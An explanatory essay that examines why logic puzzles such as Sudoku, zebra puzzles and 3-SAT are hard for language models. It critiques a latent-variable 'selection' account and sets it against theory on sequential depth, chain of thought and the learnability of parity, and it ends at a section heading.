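# Why logical reasoning is hard for language models: hidden intermediate steps and their dependence on one another

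## Logic puzzles and how language models work through them

Large language models are neural networks that learn to continue text, and logic puzzles are a standard test of how well they reason. A Sudoku requires almost no knowledge of the world, so a wrong answer suggests faulty reasoning rather than a missing fact, and a short program can check the result. Shah, Dikkala and colleagues gave 3,000 Sudokus to GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two leading models of the time, and neither completed any of them (*Causal Language Modeling Can Elicit Search and Reasoning Capabilities on Logic Puzzles*, 2024). By May 2026, a general-purpose reasoning model had solved a famous open problem in mathematics, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026).

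Any explanation of why such reasoning is hard must therefore account for the old failures without predicting ones that no longer happen. In *Selection, Reflection and Self-Refinement*, Deng, Sun and colleagues (2025) proposed that the hidden steps between question and answer form a much larger space than the questions and answers themselves, and that these steps are so tightly linked that changing one forces changes in many others. To judge that proposal, a reader needs to know something about the puzzles and the ways a network can carry out a deduction.

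### Sudoku, zebra puzzles and 3-SAT

Each of these is a constraint satisfaction problem, a task of assigning values to variables so that a set of rules all hold. *Difficulty Rating of Sudoku Puzzles* (Pelánek, 2014) describes such a problem as a set of variables, a set of possible values for each variable, and a set of constraints. Each constraint applies to some of the variables and specifies which combinations of values they may take together. Timetabling and scheduling problems have the same form.

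In Sudoku, the variables are the 81 cells of a 9×9 grid and the values are the digits 1 to 9. Every row, column and 3×3 box must contain each digit exactly once. The clues fix some cells in advance, and a proper puzzle has exactly one solution. Simonis, in *Sudoku as a Constraint Problem*, cites a count of about 6.7 × 10²¹ valid completed grids, and as few as seventeen clues can determine one of them.

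A zebra puzzle, also known as an Einstein puzzle, describes a row of houses and asks who lives in each one and what their attributes are, such as their drink or hobby. In a three-house example from *ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025), the cook lives directly to the left of the milk drinker, and the milk drinker does not live in the second house. The milk drinker must therefore live in the third house and the cook in the second. Two other clues are that Eric drinks milk and that Arnold does not live in the first house, so Eric lives in the third house, Arnold in the second and Peter in the first. With N houses and M kinds of attribute, there are (N!)^M possible arrangements before any clues are applied. This example has 216, and a puzzle with six houses and six attributes, the largest size in the ZebraLogic collection, has about 1.4 × 10¹⁷.

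In a 3-SAT puzzle, the task is to choose true or false for every variable so that every clause contains at least one true literal. A literal is a variable or its negation, and a clause joins three literals with "or". *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (Hazra, Venturato and colleagues, 2025) presents the puzzle as a restaurant order that has to satisfy everyone at the table. Ada, for example, likes pie and dislikes burgers and ravioli, so she is satisfied if the table orders pie, skips burgers, or skips ravioli. 3-SAT gets so much attention because computer scientists can translate many planning and scheduling problems into it.

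All three puzzles are NP-complete if their size is unlimited. Roughly, this means that a proposed solution is quick to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. An ordinary Sudoku is small enough for a conventional program to solve quickly. Norvig (2006), in *Solving Every Sudoku Puzzle*, needed about a page of code for the main idea, and Pelánek remarks that a simple solver can solve 1,000 puzzles in under a second. Any difficulty in a 9×9 grid therefore depends on the kind of solver.

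### A small Sudoku in full

A 4×4 Sudoku keeps the rules and shrinks the board. Each row, each column and each of the four 2×2 boxes must contain 1, 2, 3 and 4 once. Here is one with seven clues and nine blanks:

```
1 2 3 _
3 _ 1 _
2 1 _ _
_ _ _ _
```

The natural first step is to list, for each blank, the digits not yet in its row, column or box. Row 1 already contains 1, 2 and 3, so its blank must be 4. The bottom right corner shares no row, column or box with any clue, so it could still be any of the four digits. The table shows these lists at the start and how they shrink.

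| Blank cell | Possible digits at the start | After round one | After round two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1, column 4 | 4 | filled | filled |
| Row 2, column 2 | 4 | filled | filled |
| Row 2, column 4 | 2, 4 | 2 | filled |
| Row 3, column 3 | 4 | filled | filled |
| Row 3, column 4 | 3, 4 | 3 | filled |
| Row 4, column 1 | 4 | filled | filled |
| Row 4, column 2 | 3, 4 | 3 | filled |
| Row 4, column 3 | 2, 4 | 2 | filled |
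| Row 4, column 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 1 |

Four cells have only one possible digit at the start, and in each it is 4. None of the four depends on the others, so a solver can fill them in any order or all together. Those 4s rule out 4 in every remaining empty cell, which leaves four more cells with one possible digit. Filling these in the second round puts a 2 and a 3 in the same row and column as the bottom right corner, leaving 1 as its only possible digit. The solver fills that corner in the third round, and the finished rows read 1234, 3412, 2143 and 4321.

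This process, called propagation, uses the rules to remove values that can no longer hold, which often forces further values. Here it took nine steps but only three rounds. A puzzle's chain depth is the number of rounds it needs when the solver fills all the currently forced cells together in each round, so this puzzle has a chain depth of three. A solver that could fill four cells at once would finish the first round faster, but under this rule it would still have to wait for the second round to fill the corner. When modelling human solvers, Pelánek also distinguishes steps that can run in parallel from steps that must run in sequence.

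The whole solution depends on the lists in the table, but they are not in the clues or the completed grid. They are a first example of latent variables, which are quantities that matter to the solution but appear in neither the question nor the answer.

Because every step was forced, the working also proves that no second solution exists. In general, finding a solution does not prove that it is the only one. Williams (2026), in *Measuring Sudoku Difficulty*, treats finding a solution and proving it unique as separate tasks, since the second requires ruling out every alternative. Williams finds that the effort one task takes may not be closely related to the effort the other takes.

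Any figure for chain depth depends on what we assume the solver can spot at a glance. The figure of three assumes the solver spots only what Sudoku players call naked singles, cells with one remaining digit, because the rounds above used nothing else. Solvers can also look for hidden singles, digits with only one remaining place in some row, column or box. In the bottom row at the start, only the corner can take a 1, so the 1 must go there, even though the corner's own list still has four digits in it. If hidden singles count as forced too, all nine blanks are forced at once and the chain depth drops to one.

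Propagation is no longer enough when blanks remain and none of the solver's rules can eliminate another digit. The solver then turns to backtracking, in which it guesses a value, follows the consequences, and undoes the guess if they contradict a rule of the puzzle.

Where that point falls again depends on the solver's rules, and Simonis measured how much. Of 45 puzzles that *The Times* graded "difficult", a program using only naked singles finished 18%. With a second set of variables that let it use hidden singles as well, it finished 93%. On 7,611 puzzles with only seventeen clues each, the same two programs finished none and 49%, and the strongest propagation scheme finished about 86%. The rest were solved once that kind of propagation could also test each remaining digit and strike out any that led straight to a contradiction, which is arguably a form of guessing. Lagerkvist (2026), in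 *From constraint models to playable puzzle games*, grades Sudokus in a similar way, labelling each puzzle with the weakest propagation scheme that finishes it, or "Search" if none does.

### Three places to do the working

A neural network has to do something equivalent to all this, and it has three places to do it.

The first place a model can work out intermediate steps is inside a single forward pass, one run of the network from input to output through a fixed number of layers. Most language models are transformers, in which each layer updates an internal record for every token (a word or a piece of one) using the previous layer's records for that token and the ones before it. A result from one layer can feed the next, but according to *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), information travels at most as many steps as there are layers. In *Can a Neural Network Think Before It Speaks?*, Ge and Liao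 (2026) point out that it is odd for a general reasoner to use the same number of layers for the sum 2+2 as for a 30×30 maze.

A network may need fewer layers than a puzzle's chain depth, because it may have a shortcut. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) gives the example of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. Going through the string digit by digit takes as many steps as there are digits. A transformer can instead combine neighbouring pairs in its first layer, pairs of pairs in its second and so on, which handles 1,024 digits in ten layers. Hidden singles provided a similar shortcut for the 4×4 grid.

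Still, Shah and colleagues found that a small transformer could do only a little of the reasoning Sudoku requires in a single pass. They trained it to fill the blanks from top left to bottom right, whether or not the next blank was easy to work out. The network often had to derive a cell's value in one pass, before the digits that would have settled it were written. It got 58.64% of cells right but only 7.2% of whole puzzles. A network trained to fill cells in the order a conventional solver found them solved 87.18% of puzzles. The need to guess cannot explain the gap, because the researchers kept only puzzles that seven common human strategies can solve without guessing. Finding the next cell seems to have been harder than working out its value. When the second network was told which cell the solver would fill next, its accuracy on individual cells rose to 99.02%.

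That second network was already using the second place, text. A chain of thought is the intermediate text a language model writes before its answer. Each token requires another forward pass, which can read everything written so far. Once the model has written that row 1, column 4 holds a 4, later passes can use the 4 as they use a clue. Solving the corner cell in round three then takes no more depth than solving the cells in round one. In the terms of *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, writing sends signals from deep in the network back to its first layers, carrying the state of the problem forward.

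A model's written steps may leave out some of its working. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained an eight-layer transformer on Sudoku solutions written as a series of placements, such as a 9 in row 3, column 5. The text never listed the possible digits for each cell. Yet simple classifiers applied to the network's internal activity in its middle layers, just after the clues, recovered the full list for any given cell without error. The network seemed to build these lists from a record of which digits each row, column and box already contained. When the researchers overwrote the relevant part of that record, the network's top choice for the next placement changed in 99% of cases, so the network was using the record, not just storing it. The network was small and trained only on Sudoku, and a general language model may work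 differently, but the result shows that a transformer can learn a puzzle's latent variables from text that never mentions them. Researchers still disagree about how faithfully a chain of thought reflects the computation behind it, as Quanta Magazine describes.

Unlike a person using pencil and paper, a language model cannot erase what it has written, so it can correct an earlier statement only by writing more. The network in *Teaching Transformers to Solve Combinatorial Problems through Efficient Trial & Error* (2025) fills every cell that the basic rules determine, then guesses a digit for another cell and continues. If some cell ends up with no possible digit, the network writes a special token that marks a dead end and tries a different digit in the cell where it guessed. The abandoned digits stay in the text, and the network must avoid treating them as facts on every later pass. Hazra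 and colleagues saw much the same behaviour in DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model whose chains of thought on 3-SAT resemble a tree search with backtracking.

The third place is an internal state that the network repeatedly revises. A recurrent, or looped, network applies the same layers to its own internal state many times. According to *LoopCoder-v2* (2026), a block of L layers applied R times has an effective depth of R × L without any added learned parameters, so eight layers run sixteen times have an effective depth of 128. Ge and Liao use Sudoku to argue for this design, since a solver would probably keep a structured record of the constraints rather than write sentences about what row 3 cannot contain. A looped network can also overwrite a wrong digit anywhere in the grid on its next round, whereas a chain of thought would have to append a correction. The drawback is time, because each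 loop has to wait for the one before it.

Written steps and loops can partly replace each other. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) constructs a family of networks that can do the same computation with many loops and little text or few loops and more text. Deng and colleagues chose loops for the network they based on their theory.

The rules of Sudoku fit in one sentence, and seven clues were enough to determine all nine blanks in the 4×4 grid. Why, then, is the task hard for language models?

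## The argument: a large space of hidden steps, tightly linked

Deng and colleagues argue that a language model learning to reason is much like someone studying a book of solved Sudokus, who sees the clues and the finished grids but none of the working in between. They think this hidden working is hard to learn because there is so much of it and its parts are tightly linked.

The researchers posted the argument in October 2025 and published it at ICLR 2026, one of the main machine learning conferences. They criticized the field for raising scores with bigger models and more data without explaining why reasoning is hard for machines. Training on written chains of thought, they wrote, often taught models to copy the "surface form of human explanations" and miss the structure underneath. To describe that structure, they borrowed an idea from causal modelling, the study of how to work out causes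 from data.

### Data that appear only if a condition holds

Suppose that ear infections and throat infections occur independently. A researcher who looks only at patients of an ear, nose and throat clinic will still find a link between them. A patient there without an ear infection is more likely to have a throat infection, because they must have come for some reason. *Inferring Causal Relationships Between Risk Factors and Outcomes* uses this example to show how two things can be linked when neither causes the other. The link comes entirely from the condition for entering the data, which causal modellers call a selection mechanism.

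Medical researchers usually treat selection as a nuisance. *Causal Inference in Clinical Research* lists it among the problems that can distort a study even after researchers have dealt with every common cause. *Detecting and Identifying Selection Structure in Sequential Data* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2024), which shares two authors with the 2025 argument, instead treats selection as a clue to how the data arose. It defines a selection variable S as one that depends on two or more observed variables, and a case enters the data only if S = 1. The observed distribution is therefore the distribution given S = 1, which may be quite different from the distribution before selection.

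One example from Zheng and colleagues is a composer who keeps some combinations of bars and discards others. When they ran their method on a guitar part from *Hotel California*, it linked the first and fifth bars through selection, which agrees with the song's chord progression. In another example, a dataset of share prices contains only days on which an earlier return and a later price both passed some threshold, so the return will seem to drive the price. They argued that a model that treats each item in a sequence as a function of the items before it, as language models do, may learn a needlessly complicated account of links that come from selection.

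Sudoku is a good example because no cell causes another. A machine that fills a 4×4 grid with random digits from 1 to 4, choosing each one independently, can produce 4¹⁶ grids, or about 4.3 billion. Discarding every grid that breaks a rule leaves 288, and in these the digits are closely linked even though the machine never linked them. Zheng and colleagues note that when every pair in a group is subject to selection, a single condition can replace all the pairwise ones. In a 4×4 grid, for example, the six conditions that each require two cells in a row to differ become one condition, that the row has no repeats.

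Deng and colleagues write the process as a formula:

```
p(x, y) = ∫ p(z) · p(x, y | z) · 1[S(z) = 1] dz
```

Here x is the question, y is the answer and z stands for the latent variables. In Sudoku, x is the grid of clues and y is the set of digits that belong in the blanks. The term p(z) measures how likely each value of z is before anyone applies the rules, and p(x, y | z) measures how likely z is to produce this question and answer. In the simplest case, each z produces exactly one pair, written (x, y) = g(z). The last term equals 1 if z satisfies the selection condition and 0 otherwise, so the integral includes only valid values of z.

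With the random machine, z is a whole grid, and every grid has the same p(z). The function g splits the grid into clues and blanks, and S(z) = 1 for only 288 grids. Strictly speaking, the total should be divided by the probability that S(z) = 1, so that the probabilities of the remaining pairs sum to one.

Solving a puzzle uses this distribution in one direction, from x to y. Only one of the 288 grids agrees with the seven clues of the earlier 4×4 example, so all the probability falls on that grid. Deng and colleagues propose training a network only on questions and answers that already obey the rules, without giving it S as a checking tool. They expect it to learn from these examples to favour valid states.

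*Identifying Selections for Unsupervised Subtask Discovery*, by Qiu, Zheng and Zhang, applies the same idea to long tasks, explaining their subtasks as the result of selection on actions. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) arranges selection variables in levels, where each variable permits only some of the combinations its parts could form. Deng and colleagues concede that the selection account may be too simple to describe how people reason in general.

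### 362,880 ways to fill nine blanks

The first of their two hypotheses, the latent-space claim, concerns Z_S, the set of all z that satisfy S(z) = 1. They propose that Z_S is much larger than the observation space X × Y, the set of possible question-answer pairs, even when each admissible z produces exactly one pair. A preprint version has "exponentially larger" where the ICLR version has "much larger". A typical pair must then correspond to many values of z, and computing its probability requires summing over all of them. They illustrate this with a mathematics problem that contains a few numbers and has a single correct answer, which a solver could still reach through a huge number of derivations.

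An appendix turns the claim into a count. Take a puzzle with n blanks and S complete solutions, where S is now a number and no longer the selection condition. A solution path consists of one complete solution together with an order in which to write its digits into the blanks. For any one solution there are n choices of which blank to fill first, n − 1 choices for the next, and so on down to one, which makes n! orders. Paths that end in different solutions are different paths, so the totals for the S solutions add up:

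```
number of solution paths = S · n!
```

A single observed grid of clues allows all of these paths. The 4×4 example has nine blanks and one solution, so it has 9! = 362,880 paths.

The number of solution paths grows very quickly. *There is no 16-Clue Sudoku* (McGuire, Tugemann and Civario, 2012) proved that seventeen is the minimum number of clues for a 9×9 Sudoku. A puzzle with seventeen clues has 64 blanks and about 1.3 × 10⁸⁹ solution paths, or orders in which the right digits can be written. That is far more than the roughly 1.2 × 10⁶¹ ways to fill those blanks with digits, right or wrong.

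In this count, the solver may write any digit at any time, including digits that nothing has yet determined. Deng and colleagues note that if each step may fill only a logically forced cell, a puzzle with one solution has between 1 and n! paths, and that the exact number is hard to calculate.

Both ends of that range can occur. A puzzle in which each new digit forces exactly one more can be solved in only one order. In the 4×4 example, a solver who uses only naked singles and finishes each round before starting the next can fill the blanks in 4! × 4! × 1! = 576 orders. If the solver also uses hidden singles, all nine blanks are forced from the start and all 362,880 orders are possible. The count is therefore highest when the puzzle needs only one round, which makes it hard to use as a measure of difficulty.

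Still, the idea behind the number is worth taking seriously, because ordinary training data contain only a question and an answer, and the learner has to find a usable path among many. Shah and colleagues' small transformer did far better on Sudoku when its training showed the order in which a conventional solver fills the cells, which in effect gave it one good path out of n! possible ones. That result fits the latent-space claim, but it fits equally well with the idea that, without that order, a network has too few layers to work out a digit before the digits supporting it have been written.

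### What happens when one clue changes

The second hypothesis, the dependence claim, concerns how the parts of z fit together. Write z as a list of components z₁ to z_m, and write z₋ᵢ for all of them except the i-th. The claim is that the following probability distribution is "highly concentrated":

```
p(z_i | z_-i, S(z) = 1)
```

If we know every other component and that the rules hold, almost all the probability for the remaining component falls on one or a few values. Deng and colleagues infer that changing one component will typically require coordinated changes to many others.

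The cells of a finished 4×4 Sudoku are an extreme case of dependence. If one cell is covered and you haven't seen the rest of the grid, each of the four digits has a probability of 1/4. Once you see the other three cells in its row, the missing digit has a probability of 1. With two tossed coins, by contrast, seeing the first doesn't change the probabilities for the second.

A cascade occurs in the 4×4 example if the clue in row 3, column 2 changes from 1 to 3 and the other six clues stay the same.

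```
Before         After
1 2 3 4        1 2 3 4
3 4 1 2        3 4 1 2
2 1 4 3        2 3 4 1
4 3 2 1        4 1 2 3
```

Row 3 now starts with 2 and 3, so it still needs a 1 and a 4. Column 3 already has a 1, so the 4 goes there and the 1 replaces the 3 at the end of the row. Column 2 now contains 2, 4 and 3, so its bottom cell changes from 3 to 1. Column 4 contains 4, 2 and 1, so its bottom cell changes from 1 to 3. Three cells have changed besides the clue, and the last two rows now read 2341 and 4123.

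These three repairs only work together, because after any one or two of them some row or column still has a repeated digit. A solver who checked each change separately, and kept it only if the grid became valid, would reject every first step. The dependence claim is most persuasive here, because it explains why a model could get most of a grid right and still need several linked corrections to solve it.

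The cascade changes only three of the nine blanks. The formula also implies less than its explanation in words suggests. If the other components fix z_i completely, then changing z_i requires changing at least one of them, but not necessarily many. For example, in a string of 0s and 1s with an even number of 1s, each digit is determined by the rest, yet after flipping one digit we can make the number of 1s even again by flipping just one other. Changes spread further in Sudoku because every cell belongs to a row, a column and a box.

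Deng and colleagues apply the claim to reasoning well beyond puzzles. They write that changing a single principle or logical step in a longer argument often leads to a series of other changes to keep the argument consistent.

### What z stands for

The two hypotheses support each other only if they describe the same z, but z changes meaning several times during the argument.

| Meaning of z | Where it appears | Is the latent space larger than the observation space? | Does one change force others? |
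|---|---|---|---|
| The rules of the task | The selection formula | No, every Sudoku has the same few rules | No |
| Derivations | The mathematics example | Yes | Often, since later steps rest on earlier ones |
| Solution orders | The appendix count | Yes, n! orders for each solution | Very little, since two cells can swap places |
| Digits in the grid | The Sudoku example for the dependence claim | No, question and answer together already show them | Yes |
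| A network's internal vector | The design of their network | Depends on the network | Depends on what the network has learned |

Officially, z means "latent rules". The ICLR version gives "Row" as one value of z, with S = 1 when a new digit differs from every digit already in its row. Under this reading, a 9×9 Sudoku has 27 rules, one for each row, column and box, and they are the same in every puzzle. Neither hypothesis can be true of these rules, because there are very few of them and one could drop the rule about boxes without changing the rule about rows.

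The latent-space claim requires z to mean derivations or solution orders, but the dependence claim, at least as illustrated with Sudoku, requires it to mean digits. Z could cover both, since a solution path in the appendix consists of a solution and an order, but each hypothesis would then depend on a different part of the path. There are many orders, but they are only loosely linked when the solver may fill any cell at any time. The tight links are among the digits, and a proper puzzle has only one correct set of those.

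The lists of possible digits from the worked example come closer to satisfying both hypotheses. Each of the nine blanks could have any of 15 non-empty lists, so there are 15⁹, or about 38 billion, combinations of lists, compared with 262,144 ways to write digits into the blanks. The lists also affect one another, because filling a cell shortens the lists of its neighbours. Treating these lists as the hidden steps may be the best reading of the argument, but the clues and the solver's rules determine what the lists contain after each round, so a solver never has to search through the 38 billion combinations.

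A network's internal vector is a set of numbers that the network computes, and it could encode digits, lists, or something no person would recognise. Kniazev and Fijalkow found that a network can learn the lists. However, the selection formula does not predict which variables a network will learn.

### Why revise the same state again and again?

From the two hypotheses, Deng and colleagues infer that a model should revise its latent state many times. If the latent space is too large to find the right z in a single step, the model can narrow it down gradually. They express this as an equation:

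```
z = f(z, x)
```

The function f takes the current state and the question and returns a revised state. A z that satisfies the equation is a fixed point, meaning that applying f again doesn't change it. The model starts from a state of all zeros and applies f repeatedly, removing invalid possibilities as it goes.

Because the hidden steps depend on one another, a model that has learned to get from x to a good first z still has reason to keep updating z. Parts of z may disagree, and correcting one part can introduce an error in another. The paper therefore proposes removing the question after a while and applying f repeatedly to z alone, so that z has to become consistent with itself. It builds a looped network that does this and proves that the updates converge, provided that each one brings any two states closer together.

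Propagation on the 4×4 grid is a simple example of such an f. Each round takes the current lists and the clues and returns shorter lists, until the third round, after which nothing changes and the lists are at a fixed point. On a harder puzzle, propagation can reach a fixed point without solving the puzzle.

Four of the same researchers had already made a related criticism. In *Reflection-Window Decoding*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued that generating text one token at a time is inherently suboptimal because it has no built-in way to correct what the model has already written. They judged a response by its overall probability, and making the best choice at each step may not maximise that.

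But why should the model need its previous state at all? A sufficiently good function could in principle go straight from x to z, and Deng and colleagues accept that this would be "mathematically equivalent". Their reply is that a direct mapping leaves too many solutions open, and they support it with a linear state-space model, a standard description of a hidden quantity that changes over time:

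```
z_t = A · z_(t-1) + w_t
x_t = C · z_t + v_t
```

In the first line, the hidden state z at time t depends on the previous state and random noise w. In the second, we observe only x, which depends on the hidden state and measurement noise v. The matrix A determines how the state changes, and C determines which features of it we can see. The important assumption is that x contains fewer numbers than z.

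Suppose the hidden state is a pair of numbers and we observe only their sum, which is 10. Any pair with that sum, such as (3, 7) or (9, 1), fits equally well. Suppose we also know that the previous state was (4, 5) and that the state tends to change only a little. If we ignore measurement noise and treat changes in the two numbers alike, the most likely pair is (4.5, 5.5), because it is the closest to (4, 5) that adds up to 10. The appendix proves that, in general, the best estimates from the observations alone form a line, plane or larger flat set, but adding what we know about the starting state and how states change leaves exactly one best estimate.

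The mathematics is sound, but it fits Sudoku poorly. In the state-space model, the earlier states help supply information that the observation lacks, but the clues in a proper Sudoku already determine every blank. The model also receives a new observation at each time t, whereas a Sudoku solver looks at the same clues in every round. The clues leave z open only when it means the order of filling, and in that case any valid order works.

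The example shows that we should use the whole history when the latest observation is incomplete. It doesn't show that repeated revision is necessary, even for the state-space model. The single best estimate is a fixed linear function of all the observations, so a computer can find it by solving one set of equations.

Eight years earlier, *Recurrent Relational Networks* (Palm, Paquet and Winther, 2017) gave a better reason for keeping the previous state, which is that the network can work towards a solution without starting from scratch at every update. The paper studied problems that need a chain of interdependent steps, including puzzles whose parts "mutually constrain each other". Its network gives each Sudoku cell its own internal state. In every round, each cell sends a message to the 20 others that share its row, column or box, then updates its state using the messages it has received,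 its original clue if it has one, and its own previous state.

In the bottom right corner of the 4×4 grid, a solver that uses only naked singles can fill in the 1 immediately if it has the lists from round two. Starting again from the clues, it would first have to work out the 4s and then the neighbouring cells that they determine. The previous state adds no information beyond what the clues imply, but it saves the solver from repeating those steps.

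A version of Palm and colleagues' network limited to one round solved no Sudokus, while the full network, given 64 rounds, solved 96.6% of puzzles with seventeen clues. Their argument for revision depends on how many steps must happen in sequence, a number that neither of the two hypotheses includes.

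## A rival explanation: too few steps in sequence, and steps that training never shows

A separate body of theory, most of it older than Deng and colleagues' argument, deals with the number of steps that must happen in sequence. One part concerns what a transformer could compute with perfectly chosen weights, and the other concerns which weights training can find. Neither part treats the size of a latent space as the main obstacle.

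### Five cups and a long list of shuffles

Five cups labelled A to E stand in a row. Swapping the first two cups, then the second and third, gives BCADE. Making the same swaps in the opposite order gives CABDE. Because the order matters, the obvious way to follow a long list of shuffles is to apply them one at a time and keep track of the current row. Mathematicians call each shuffle a permutation and the combined effect of several shuffles their composition.

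A transformer has the same number of layers for ten shuffles as for ten thousand. Each layer handles all the tokens at once, so a longer list adds parallel work but no more steps in sequence. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) describes the resulting limit using a class of problems called TC0. A problem is in TC0 if circuits of some fixed depth can solve it for inputs of any length, using a number of gates that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. The gates compute AND, OR, NOT and majority, which outputs 1 if most of its inputs are 1. In the idealised models that theorists study, a transformer that answers in one forward pass can solve only problems in TC0. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results for transformers without a chain of thought support this limit.

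Majority gates make counting possible, so TC0 includes parity, the problem of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. The order of the digits doesn't affect the answer. Shuffles are harder because their order matters, so a total isn't enough. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) considers whether a list of shuffles returns all five cups to their starting places. It proves that no fixed number of layers is enough for lists of every length if TC0 is smaller than NC1, a class whose circuits may get deeper in proportion to the logarithm of the input length. Most theorists believe TC0 is smaller, but *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) still lists this as an unproven conjecture.

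The theorem still allows a real network to succeed on short lists. Two neighbouring shuffles combine into one, so the pairing shortcut for odd and even strings works here too. Ten rounds are enough for 1,024 shuffles.

Logical deduction probably has no such shortcut in general. Given rules of the form "if A and B are true, then C is true", a solver can start from the known facts and apply the rules until nothing new follows. This is propagation without guessing. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that this problem, Horn-clause satisfiability, is P-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve in polynomial time (a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input length). Unless TC0 contains all such problems, one forward pass cannot solve it at every size, and even puzzles that never require backtracking can be too deep for a single pass. These theorems concern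 problems that grow without limit, though, and a 9×9 Sudoku has a fixed size, so they suggest a source of Sudoku's difficulty but don't prove it.

### What written steps add

If the model writes down the row of cups after each shuffle, each pass only has to apply one more shuffle. As Li and colleagues put it, writing a result back into the input resets its depth to zero. They proved that a transformer of fixed depth can simulate any circuit of T gates using about T written steps, where each token holds the output of one gate. The network produces the next token by looking up the two earlier values that feed the next gate and combining them.

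Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much a transformer gains from different amounts of writing.

| Written steps for an input of length n | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | Only problems solvable with memory proportional to log n |
| About n | Anything a machine with a fixed number of internal states can do in one reading of the input, including the five cups |
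| Up to any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

The positive results in the table assume a somewhat idealised form of attention and a small change to how the network normalises its internal values. They also assume that the precision of the numbers inside the network increases slowly as the text gets longer. Merrill and Sabharwal add that running so many passes of a large transformer would probably be impractical.

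Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, have since shown that even small increases in the number of steps matter. Some problems can be solved with about n^1.01 written steps but not with any number proportional to n, and similarly small increases matter at larger budgets. Earlier results implied a gap only between budgets as far apart as n and n^9. The new proof narrows this gap by padding inputs with filler symbols, without relying on an unproven conjecture about TC0. For some problems, then, no training can make a transformer's working much shorter.

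An experiment by Li and colleagues separates the need for sequential steps from the benefit of extra training data. They trained small transformers on the shuffling task in several ways. One group learned to predict the row after every shuffle but could not read those intermediate rows when predicting the next. Another learned the same rows as a chain of thought and could read each one before predicting the next. The first group's accuracy was mostly about 20%, no better than guessing a number from 1 to 5, while the second learned the task well. Training on the correct intermediate rows was therefore not enough for this task when the network could not read them to predict later rows. On sums modulo 7, which a network can compute in parallel, the first method also worked for lists of moderate length.

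A chain of thought can also include backtracking. In *Can Transformers Reason Logically?*, Pan, Ganesh and colleagues (2024) designed the weights of a seven-layer transformer that solves any 3-SAT puzzle up to a chosen size. Before writing each token, the network compares its current true-or-false choices with all the clauses at once. If a clause has only one literal left that could make it true, the network writes that literal. If no literal is forced, it guesses one. If a clause has become false, it writes a backtracking token and returns to an earlier guess.

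With p variables, this network might need as many as p × 2^(p+1) tokens, which is about 42 million for 20 variables. Pan and colleagues ran it on 102,000 random puzzles with 4 to 20 variables, chosen near the point where puzzles are about equally likely to have a solution or not. It got every answer right, and its working stayed within a bound of about 485 tokens for 20 variables. There are over a million ways to assign 20 variables, but propagation ruled out most of them before the network had to try them, so the number of possibilities was a very poor guide to the amount of work.

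The researchers then trained ordinary transformers, with 70 million and 160 million parameters, on 500,000 examples of this working. The networks classified puzzles of the sizes used in training as solvable or unsolvable with at least 99.1% accuracy. The test puzzles included pairs that differed in a single literal, only one of which had a solution. Accuracy fell sharply on puzzles with more variables than those in training. Suitable weights existed for these larger puzzles, but training had not produced them.

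### Parity: easy to compute, hard to learn

Parity makes the gap between computing and learning especially clear. The string 10110 contains three 1s, so its parity is odd, and flipping any one digit would make it even. A person can read the string from left to right and write down the parity after each digit, which gives odd, odd, even, odd, odd. Each entry depends only on the previous entry and one new digit.

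A network trained only on strings and final answers never encounters those entries. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, studied a harder version in which only half of the positions count and the network has to discover which half. With 32 digits, there are about 601 million ways to choose that half. Training works by small improvements, but a guess with 15 of the 16 positions right still matches the true answer on exactly half of all strings, which is no better than chance.

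Wies and colleagues then added intermediate answers to the training data: the parity of pairs of relevant digits, then of groups of four, and so on up to the whole set. They proved that the number of training updates needed grows polynomially with the length of the string when the data include these answers, and exponentially when they don't. In their experiment, a transformer the size of BERT-base, an early language model, learned the 32-digit task easily with the intermediate answers, but without them it had learned nothing after more than two million updates. The number of possible halves was the same in both cases, so it cannot alone explain the difficulty.

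Their proof that the intermediate answers help applies to a simple recurrent network, not a transformer. Their proof that learning fails without them applies to training on the exact average error over all inputs, but not to every method that trains on random samples. In a more general version of the result, a network can learn any problem solvable in polynomial time if the training data include enough intermediate answers. Under standard assumptions from cryptography or complexity theory, some of these problems are impossible for any efficient method to learn from final answers alone.

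Transformers struggle with parity even when the parity is taken over every digit. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) distinguishes two possible reasons. The model may be unable to represent the function, or a rugged error surface may keep training from finding it. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, offer an explanation of the second kind. They measure a function's average sensitivity, which is the number of single-digit flips that would change the output, averaged over inputs. It is n for parity on n digits, grows roughly as the square root of n for majority, and is 1 for a function that returns the first digit.

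Hahn and Rofin proved that if average sensitivity grows in proportion to input length, tiny random changes to a transformer's weights will substantially change its outputs on long strings. The weights that work therefore lie in a very narrow range, which training is likely to miss. They measured sharpness, or how much small weight changes affect the outputs, in networks trained on strings of 4 to 30 digits. It rose steadily with length for parity but barely changed for less sensitive functions. When networks wrote out the parity after each digit, sharpness stayed low even at about 300 digits, because each written step depends on only a few inputs.

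The theorem applies to functions with a single output, in the limit of very long inputs. It covers transformers that read the whole input in both directions, whereas most language models process each token using only that token and the ones before it. Because the theorem describes only the shape of the landscape, it doesn't prove which path training will take. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) extends the idea, arguing that functions that combine more digits produce a more sharply curved landscape.

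### When looking at a few clues gives no hint

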